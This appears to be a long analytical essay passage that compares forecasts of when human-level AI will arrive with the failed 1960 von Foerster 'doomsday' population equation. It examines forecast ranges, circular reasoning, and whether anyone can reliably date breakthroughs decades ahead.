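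In contrast, Wiblin thought in July 2026 that AI might plausibly automate all AI research by 2028. He quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher in the US government, who wrote in March that existing trends were consistent with transformative AI in one to four years. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, although Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance. The groups that follow AI most closely and the wider panel have therefore not persuaded each other.

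### One name for several events

Some of this disagreement is about what AGI means. The 2022 tournament shows how much the wording matters, because many of the same people answered several versions of the question. The superforecasters thought the system with the four abilities was as likely as not to exist by 2060. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. They gave a 3.8% chance of AI making the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year.

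Definitions don't explain all of the variation. The superforecasters gave growth above 15% a lower chance by 2100 (3%) than by 2070, which is inconsistent. The experts were more inconsistent, giving 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a similar puzzle in a 2023 survey of published AI researchers. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047, but only a 20% chance that machines could automate every occupation by 2079. An occupation is a set of tasks, so one would expect the two forecasts to be fairly close. Perhaps some respondents thought people would still want human priests, or hadn't considered the questions together.

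Definitions of AGI can't explain most of the difference between the panel and *AI 2027*. The panel's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. *AI 2027* requires AGI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a standard of ability at least as demanding as the panel's. Yet the median forecast of Kokotajlo, one of its authors, is some twenty years earlier than the panel's.

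The panel's dates include a further delay, because they are for the year when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. Agreement could take a while. When a piece in Nature argued in February 2026 that the best AI systems already counted as AGI, few people took that as settling the matter. But for the delay to last twenty years, most of the panel would have to overlook machines that outperform professionals in every office, so the two groups must also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

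The vagueness of "human-level AI" limits how precise any forecast of it can become. Even afterwards, observers may disagree by years about when AI reached human level, whereas they can agree to within minutes on when a slope collapsed. A range narrower than that disagreement would mean little unless the forecaster stated exactly which event they were forecasting.

### Ranges and the time left

Few forecasters have published a series of ranges. A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked to see how the authors' probability distributions had changed over time. However, several groups have given the dates by which they see a 25% and a 50% chance, and the gap between these dates roughly measures the width of their range. The table shows this gap divided by the time left until the 50% date.

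| Forecast | Made in | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | Gap as a share of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2048 | 2060 | 32% |
| Published AI researchers, all tasks | 2023 | 2032 | 2047 | 63% |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 2027 | 2031 | 67% |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | 57% |
| Expert panel, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 | 2039 | 2050 | 46% |
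| Constant hazard rate | Any year | – | – | 58% |

Only the two Metaculus rows form a series. Between them, the gap stayed at four years while the dates moved two years later, and the fall from 67% to 57% could come entirely from rounding to whole years. 80,000 Hours reports that the Metaculus median was about 50 years away as recently as 2020. The forecast moved much closer over five years, but the available figures don't show that its relative precision improved.

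The last row is for a forecaster who knows only a constant hazard rate. The Metaculus forecasts are about as wide as that forecaster's, relative to the wait. The superforecasters and the expert panel expect AGI later, and their ranges are narrower relative to the wait. We would expect the opposite if relative precision improved as forecasters came to think the event was near, but the groups and definitions differ too much for a firm comparison.

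Kokotajlo's range is even wider. In early 2026 he expected AGI in four or five years, but the middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. That range spans at least 23 years, about five times the expected wait, compared with 3.2 times for a constant hazard rate. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance that AGI would arrive by then.

When asked whether another year of data should reduce the group's uncertainty, an author at the AI Futures Project said that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily rise. If progress turned out slower than expected, the probability would spread over more distant years. The law of total variance allows such a rise because it only rules out an increase on average.

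The authors did become somewhat more confident in their next update, in mid-2026. They had estimated the date of automated coding from the length of tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue, and the AI Futures Project reports that all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is some evidence, but less than three independent forecasts would provide, because each method sets one quantity in the same larger model. Brendan Halstead, another author, thought the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

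The same update made all the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as technically possible. Earlier forecasts had been unclear on this, and some of the authors had already assumed it. Leaving out government intervention and other deliberate delays removes some of the later dates, which can narrow a range even if no one has learned more about when AGI will arrive.

Wiblin's range of expected dates widened during 2026 because its early end moved closer while its late end stayed the same. In January he would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027, though he could imagine it in 2028. By July he could imagine it in 2027, but he still saw a very real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a similar shift at the early end. Its author's probability of full automation by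 the end of 2028 nearly doubled, from about 15% to just under 30%, which leaves more than 70% for later dates or never.

### Why keep the range wide

Some forecasters argue that anyone outside these debates should keep a wide range. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and giving a narrow range means assuming that nearly everyone who disagrees is wrong. When two equally informed people disagree, each should expect to be the one who is wrong about half the time. Many of the experts also give wide ranges, so they disagree less than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later, so someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

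The record of short-range forecasts about AI supports this advice. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer, and the ranges were much too narrow on every question. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete programming tasks that take a person about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that the tasks would be shorter than 15 hours. A month later, the forecaster thought this was too low. If people are overconfident about the next year, they have little reason to trust a narrow range for the next twenty years.

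The argument is less convincing as a reason to average everyone's dates. The dates differ partly because people are forecasting different events, and a range that covers all of them isn't a forecast of any one event. Armstrong and Sotala also point out that when large numbers of experts reach opposite conclusions, their expertise can't be what produced those conclusions. That is a good reason for a wide range, but not for centring it on the experts' average.

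A wide range of forecasts could still narrow if forecasters settled the questions that divide them. Wiblin lists four: how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without human help; whether today's systems lack some essential ability, such as original insight; how far training on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, improves performance on messier work; and whether limited computing power would keep automated research from speeding up progress more than slightly. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 can accept all the same measurements and disagree only on these questions.

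Measurements of AI have become less useful as AI has improved. The best-known, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of programming task that AI can complete. By July 2026 the best systems could do nearly all of METR's tasks, and its staff had not been able to design harder ones quickly enough. Christiano wrote that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon, and that people were "flying blind". Forecasters of AI have to keep devising new measures, each of which starts without a record of past trends, whereas sensors on a slope can keep measuring its speed until it collapses.

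## Does the argument for a distant date assume what it sets out to prove?

Forecasters of human-level AI can accept the same measurements and still predict dates decades apart, because a measurement gives a date only when combined with an assumption about what happens next. The 1960 doomsday paper also needed such assumptions, so a critic can accuse it of begging the question, which means assuming what it sets out to prove.

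Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can predict doomsday more accurately as it approaches, and that it was much closer in 1960 than in Charlemagne's time, so they could date it to within about ten years. This argument works only if population does eventually head for infinity, because otherwise there is no doomsday to approach.

The growth law also has to hold until the predicted date, since that is when the formula becomes infinite. The population counts end in 1958, so they can't show what happens in the 69 years that follow.

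Finally, 1960 has to be near the date of the singularity. The paper's evidence is that the extrapolation was only 4 percent. But that figure is the time from 1958 to 2026 divided by the length of the record, so it depends on the date. If the singularity were in 3130, as on Yakovenko's curve for the centuries before 1700, the same division would give 60 percent.

Only the claim of nearness is strictly circular. Independent evidence could support the claims that doomsday is coming and that the law will hold, which would make them ordinary premises. But we can't know how near an unscheduled event is without knowing its date, so nearness can't be a reason to trust the predicted date.

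### The error shrinks even if the law is false

The errors attributed to Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon are calculated as if each had the right equation, and so include parameter uncertainty but not model uncertainty.

The error in a predicted date is calculated from the time left according to the equation and the size of the errors in the population figures. Both would have been the same in 1960 even if population had been bound to level off in 2030. The errors in the date would still have shrunk from 300 years to 10, so their shrinking is no evidence that the law will hold.

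A rival law could have the same growth rate as the doomsday law, reduced by the fraction (*N*/10 billion)⁴, where *N* is the population. At the population of 1958, the reduction is less than 1%. The historical estimates typically deviated from the doomsday curve by about 7%, so they fit both laws equally well. If both laws start from the same population in 1960, their populations differ by only about 3% in the mid-1990s. On 13 November 2026, the doomsday law gives an infinite population and the rival law gives 9.9 billion.

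Suppose that a reader in 1960 gives the doomsday law a 20% chance of holding until the last few years, since it can't hold to the very last day on a finite planet, and gives the braked law the other 80%. The 20% is not especially harsh given the conditions that Time listed behind the forecast in 1960. Humanity would have to avoid a large-scale disaster such as nuclear war, set up a cooperative world society, develop an unlimited food supply, and go on multiplying as before. If each condition independently has a two-in-three chance of being met, the chance that all four are met is about 20%.

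The reader then looks at the population data. Data change the odds between two laws according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under one law ÷ probability of the data under the other)

Both laws fit equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the probability of the doomsday law stays at 20%. Two thousand years of population estimates have narrowed the range of values for the equation's constants, but they haven't made the equation more likely to hold.

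The margin of ±5.50 years applies only within that 20%, and this reader's median forecast is that doomsday never comes. If the margin is a standard deviation, the chance that the singularity comes within 5.5 years of the predicted date is 0.20 × 68%, or about 14%. With ten times as many independent estimates, the margin might shrink to less than two years. The chance of a singularity in the original eleven-year window would then rise to almost 20%, but more data of the same kind could not raise it above 20%.

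### A premise that held, and one that didn't

Von Foerster and colleagues did give a reason for extending their law, which was that humanity had fed itself for over 100 generations. This inductive argument is quite strong. By Laplace's rule of succession, a run of 100 successes gives a 97% chance of three more.

The principle has held so far. DeGeurin (2026) notes in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that von Foerster was right to assume that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. Population stopped following the curve anyway. Cohen, the mathematical biologist whom Gibbs interviewed, says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a little unfair, because the paper called for smaller families. But it assumed that governments would have to bring them about with laws and taxes, and its growth law has no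 term for couples who want fewer children.

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the growth law as a loop in which more people produce more technology, which supports more people. Technology continued to advance after the 1960s, but it no longer led to faster population growth. A well-fed population can grow by 3% a year, by 1% or not at all, so a hundred generations of successful feeding are no reason to expect growth to accelerate. The argument in the paper was that people would continue to be fed, which turned out to be true, but the date depended on growth continuing to accelerate.

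### The equation after 1960

People who look back on the equation usually say that it worked until the early 1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections were relatively accurate from the 1960s to the 1980s but began to falter around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also says it failed in the 1990s. The mathematician Brad Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (2010) that population was ahead of schedule at the halfway point, but that the data since then no longer supported the model.

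The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates, as reproduced in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The last column shows what the population would have been had it kept growing at its 1950s average of 1.9% a year. All figures are in billions.

| 1 January | Actual population | Doomsday equation | Constant growth of 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.66 | 3.28 | 3.62 |
| 1980 | 4.41 | 3.97 | 4.38 |
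| 1990 | 5.28 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
| 2000 | 6.13 | 6.89 | 6.42 |
| 2020 | 7.85 | 26.6 | 9.41 |

The equation was about 10% too low in 1970 and 1980. It matched the actual population around the end of 1993 only because it was crossing from too low to too high. For the start of 2020 it gave about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number. Shendruk calculates that, under the equation, population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. At the actual 2026 growth rate of 0.83%, doubling takes about 84 years.

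A forecast of constant growth was within 1% of the actual figure in 1970, 1980 and 1990. The comparison somewhat favors constant growth, because it uses today's estimates of growth in the 1950s, and forecasters in 1960 had rougher ones. Even so, constant growth, which never reaches a singularity, was more accurate than the equation in the decades when the equation did well.

### A date that moves away

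Someone who believed in the law could have repeated von Hoerner's calculation of the date after each new population count. With the constants from the 1960 paper, the time left in years is

time left = (179 billion/*N*)^(1/0.99)

In the middle of 1993 there were 5.59 billion people. Dividing 179 billion by that number gives 32.0. Applying the exponent raises this to 33.2 years, which puts the date at 2026.7.

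The growth rate gives a second date, because the time left equals 0.99 divided by that rate. If the law holds, the two dates should agree.

| Middle of | Population (billions) | Date from population | Years left | Date from growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.02 | 2022.4 | 62 | 2023 |
| 1970 | 3.69 | 2020.9 | 50 | 2019 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 2022.3 | 42 | 2035 |
| 1993 | 5.59 | 2026.7 | 33 | 2059 |
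| 2000 | 6.17 | 2030.5 | 30 | 2074 |
| 2020 | 7.89 | 2043.9 | 23 | 2130 |
| 2026 | 8.30 | 2048.7 | 22 | 2146 |

In the 33 years from 1960 to 1993, the time left implied by world population fell by 29 years, roughly as it should for a real approaching event. In the next 33 years it fell by only 11 years, and between 2020 and 2026 by little more than one. The choice of population estimates hardly matters, since the date moves by less than half a year with either the World Bank-style series in FRED's *Population, Total for World* for 1993 and 2000 or the figure of 8.2 billion for July 2026 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026).

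The date will probably keep receding. The UN projects that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084. At that size the equation gives 18 years left, and the time left grows again as population declines. If the projection is right, the predicted date will never be less than 18 years away.

A believer's margin of error would have kept narrowing. Applying the 1960 margin, about 15% of the time left, to later counts gives a range of 2026 to 2035 for someone calculating in 2000 and 2040 to 2047 for someone calculating in 2020. The later range is narrower, but it doesn't overlap with the earlier one. Forecasts behave this way when parameter uncertainty shrinks but the model is wrong.

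Dates calculated from the growth rate show the failure much sooner. Growth has been below the rate the equation requires in every year since 1975. In 1993, the population exactly matched the equation's prediction but was growing by 1.5% a year, about half the required rate. Because a population accumulates past growth, the rapid growth of the 1960s kept the total near the curve for nearly two decades after the equation had stopped working.

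Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, likewise place the change around 1970. They derive the doomsday formula as a special case of a more general growth law. In that law, a constant *K* (unrelated to the one in the doomsday equation) is positive if a larger population grows at a faster rate and negative if it grows at a slower one. Their fits give a *K* of 0.072 for the decades before the change and −0.032 for those since. They argue that older formulas can fit a limited period well but cannot predict much beyond it.

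That criticism also applies to their own law. Extending the post-1970 fit gives a world population of 73.9 billion in 2260, which they call clearly unsustainable. They can describe any switch between periods of faster and slower growth by letting *K* vary over time, but the law does not determine when *K* will change, which is what a forecaster in 1960 needed to know.

### What a defender can reply

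A conditional forecast is not circular, and the calculation in the 1960 paper remains sound even though its condition has since failed. But this defence requires the "if" in the paper's subtitle to apply throughout, and the passage on Charlemagne omits it. There, von Foerster and colleagues write that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", without mentioning that the law could fail.

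Conditional dates are also easy to produce. Zaccone and Trachenko calculate that a population explosion could occur as early as 2053 if growth returned to the pattern that ended around 1970. They don't expect this to happen. Anyone can calculate a different date for each pattern that has ever fitted the data. To turn one of these dates into a forecast, one has to estimate how likely its condition is, using evidence other than the fit.

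Eclipses provide a better defence of long lead times. In 1887 the astronomer Theodor von Oppolzer published a catalogue of solar eclipses that ran to 2161. It included the eclipse of 12 August 2026, which was then 139 years away, more than twice the lead time of the doomsday forecast. Oppolzer also extrapolated a law and assumed it would continue to hold. Nobody thinks this begged the question, so assuming a law will hold can't be a fallacy in itself.

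The law of gravity had more support than the doomsday law. Astronomers had tested it on planets, comets, tides and a long series of earlier eclipses, so they were not relying only on a fit to the Moon's past positions. They had also checked predictions over long intervals, and they knew of nothing that could move the Moon off course in the next two centuries. The doomsday law had been fitted to the history of a single population, and there was no comparable population that had followed the curve to its end. People can also change what they do after reading a forecast, and the doomsday forecast was meant to make them do so.

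Most real cases fall between these two. Geologists have enough past landslides to judge how often their law for predicting the date of one holds, whereas forecasters of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation have no comparable cases. A forecaster who relies on the eclipse reply has to show that the law has worked in other cases at a similar lead time.

Decades of successful prediction are evidence for the doomsday law, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether rival laws would have failed in the same period. If population had followed the doomsday curve perfectly from 1960 to the mid-1990s, the braked law would have differed from it by only about 3% at the end, so a reader who began with 20% confidence in the doomsday law would still be close to 20%. A count above 10 billion would have ruled out the braked law, but the doomsday equation does not reach 10 billion until 2008, when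 18 years are left. If the rival law had implied a 50% chance that population would leave the doomsday curve by some earlier date, and it had not, the reader's confidence in the doomsday law would have risen from 20% to 33%.

Population did not follow the curve that closely, and constant growth predicted it better. So the equation's record up to 1993 was no reason to prefer it to a law without a singularity. Willms offers two alternatives that bend as population grows and imply a maximum population for the planet. They have five adjustable constants, so they can fit the past more easily than the doomsday equation, and a good fit is weaker evidence that they will predict the future.

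### Has anyone shown that they can do this?

Whether or not the argument is circular, nobody has yet shown that they can date a breakthrough decades ahead. Even the 25-year record of political forecasts doesn't test this, because its questions had deadlines.

Someone's inability to imagine a method for predicting a breakthrough eighty years in advance is not evidence that no method exists. Critics sometimes ask rhetorically how anyone could possibly make such a prediction, which doesn't show that nobody can. If there is a reason in principle why these predictions must fail, the critics have to state it. Popper's argument is about the content of discoveries and doesn't settle whether their dates can be predicted. A blanket rule that nothing is predictable more than a few years ahead would also rule out Oppolzer's eclipse predictions.

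The objection is much stronger as a claim about evidence. A critic can accept that accurate dates may be possible in principle and still see no reason to believe that anyone can currently provide them. Someone in the mid-1950s could have correctly predicted that a superpower would send men to the Moon and bring them back by the end of the next decade. But a listener at the time would have had no way to distinguish that prediction from the many confident ones that failed, and its success doesn't show that the listener should have believed it.

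We should expect a few forecasts to succeed by luck, and historians will remember the people who made them. If 100 people each pick a year at random from the next 50, and the event happens in one of those years, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them picks the right year.

The lack of such a record is only weak evidence that the skill doesn't exist, because hardly anyone has tried to test for it. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that some method can date breakthroughs decades ahead, and only a 10% chance that such a method, if it exists, would have been clearly demonstrated by now. Without a demonstration, your 20% should fall to about 18%. But the missing record also gives you no reason to go above 20%, and you would need to be much more confident than that to justify a narrow range for a date in 2060.

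We can also have good reasons to expect an event without having any for dating it. Epidemiologists warned for decades that another pandemic would come, and they were right, but nothing they knew pointed to the end of 2019. Similarly, the existence of human brains is a reason to think that human-level intelligence can be built, but it doesn't indicate how long building it will take.

Early forecasts of AI show that a date based on a trend can be wrong even when the trend continues. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, and that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it before then, but anyone who had taken 2010 as a date for human-level AI would have been wrong.

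Such a date is less secure than it looks. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's speed moves the date by only 15 years. But the date also depends on how much researchers know about building human-level AI and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge, and the graph of computer speeds shows neither. A range that allows for a thousandfold error in the brain's speed doesn't allow for the possibility that this is the wrong number to use, just as the doomsday forecast's ±5.50 years didn't allow for growth slowing. Growth did slow in that case, whereas human-level AI did not follow even though the trend in computing power continued.

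The next long-range date could still be right. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That range has not yet closed, and some forecasters now expect human-level AI within it. If superhuman AI arrives by 2030, Vinge will have been right more than thirty years ahead, a better result than almost any in the existing record. It would still be one success, for a range 25 years wide, in a field where many other people had also published dates.
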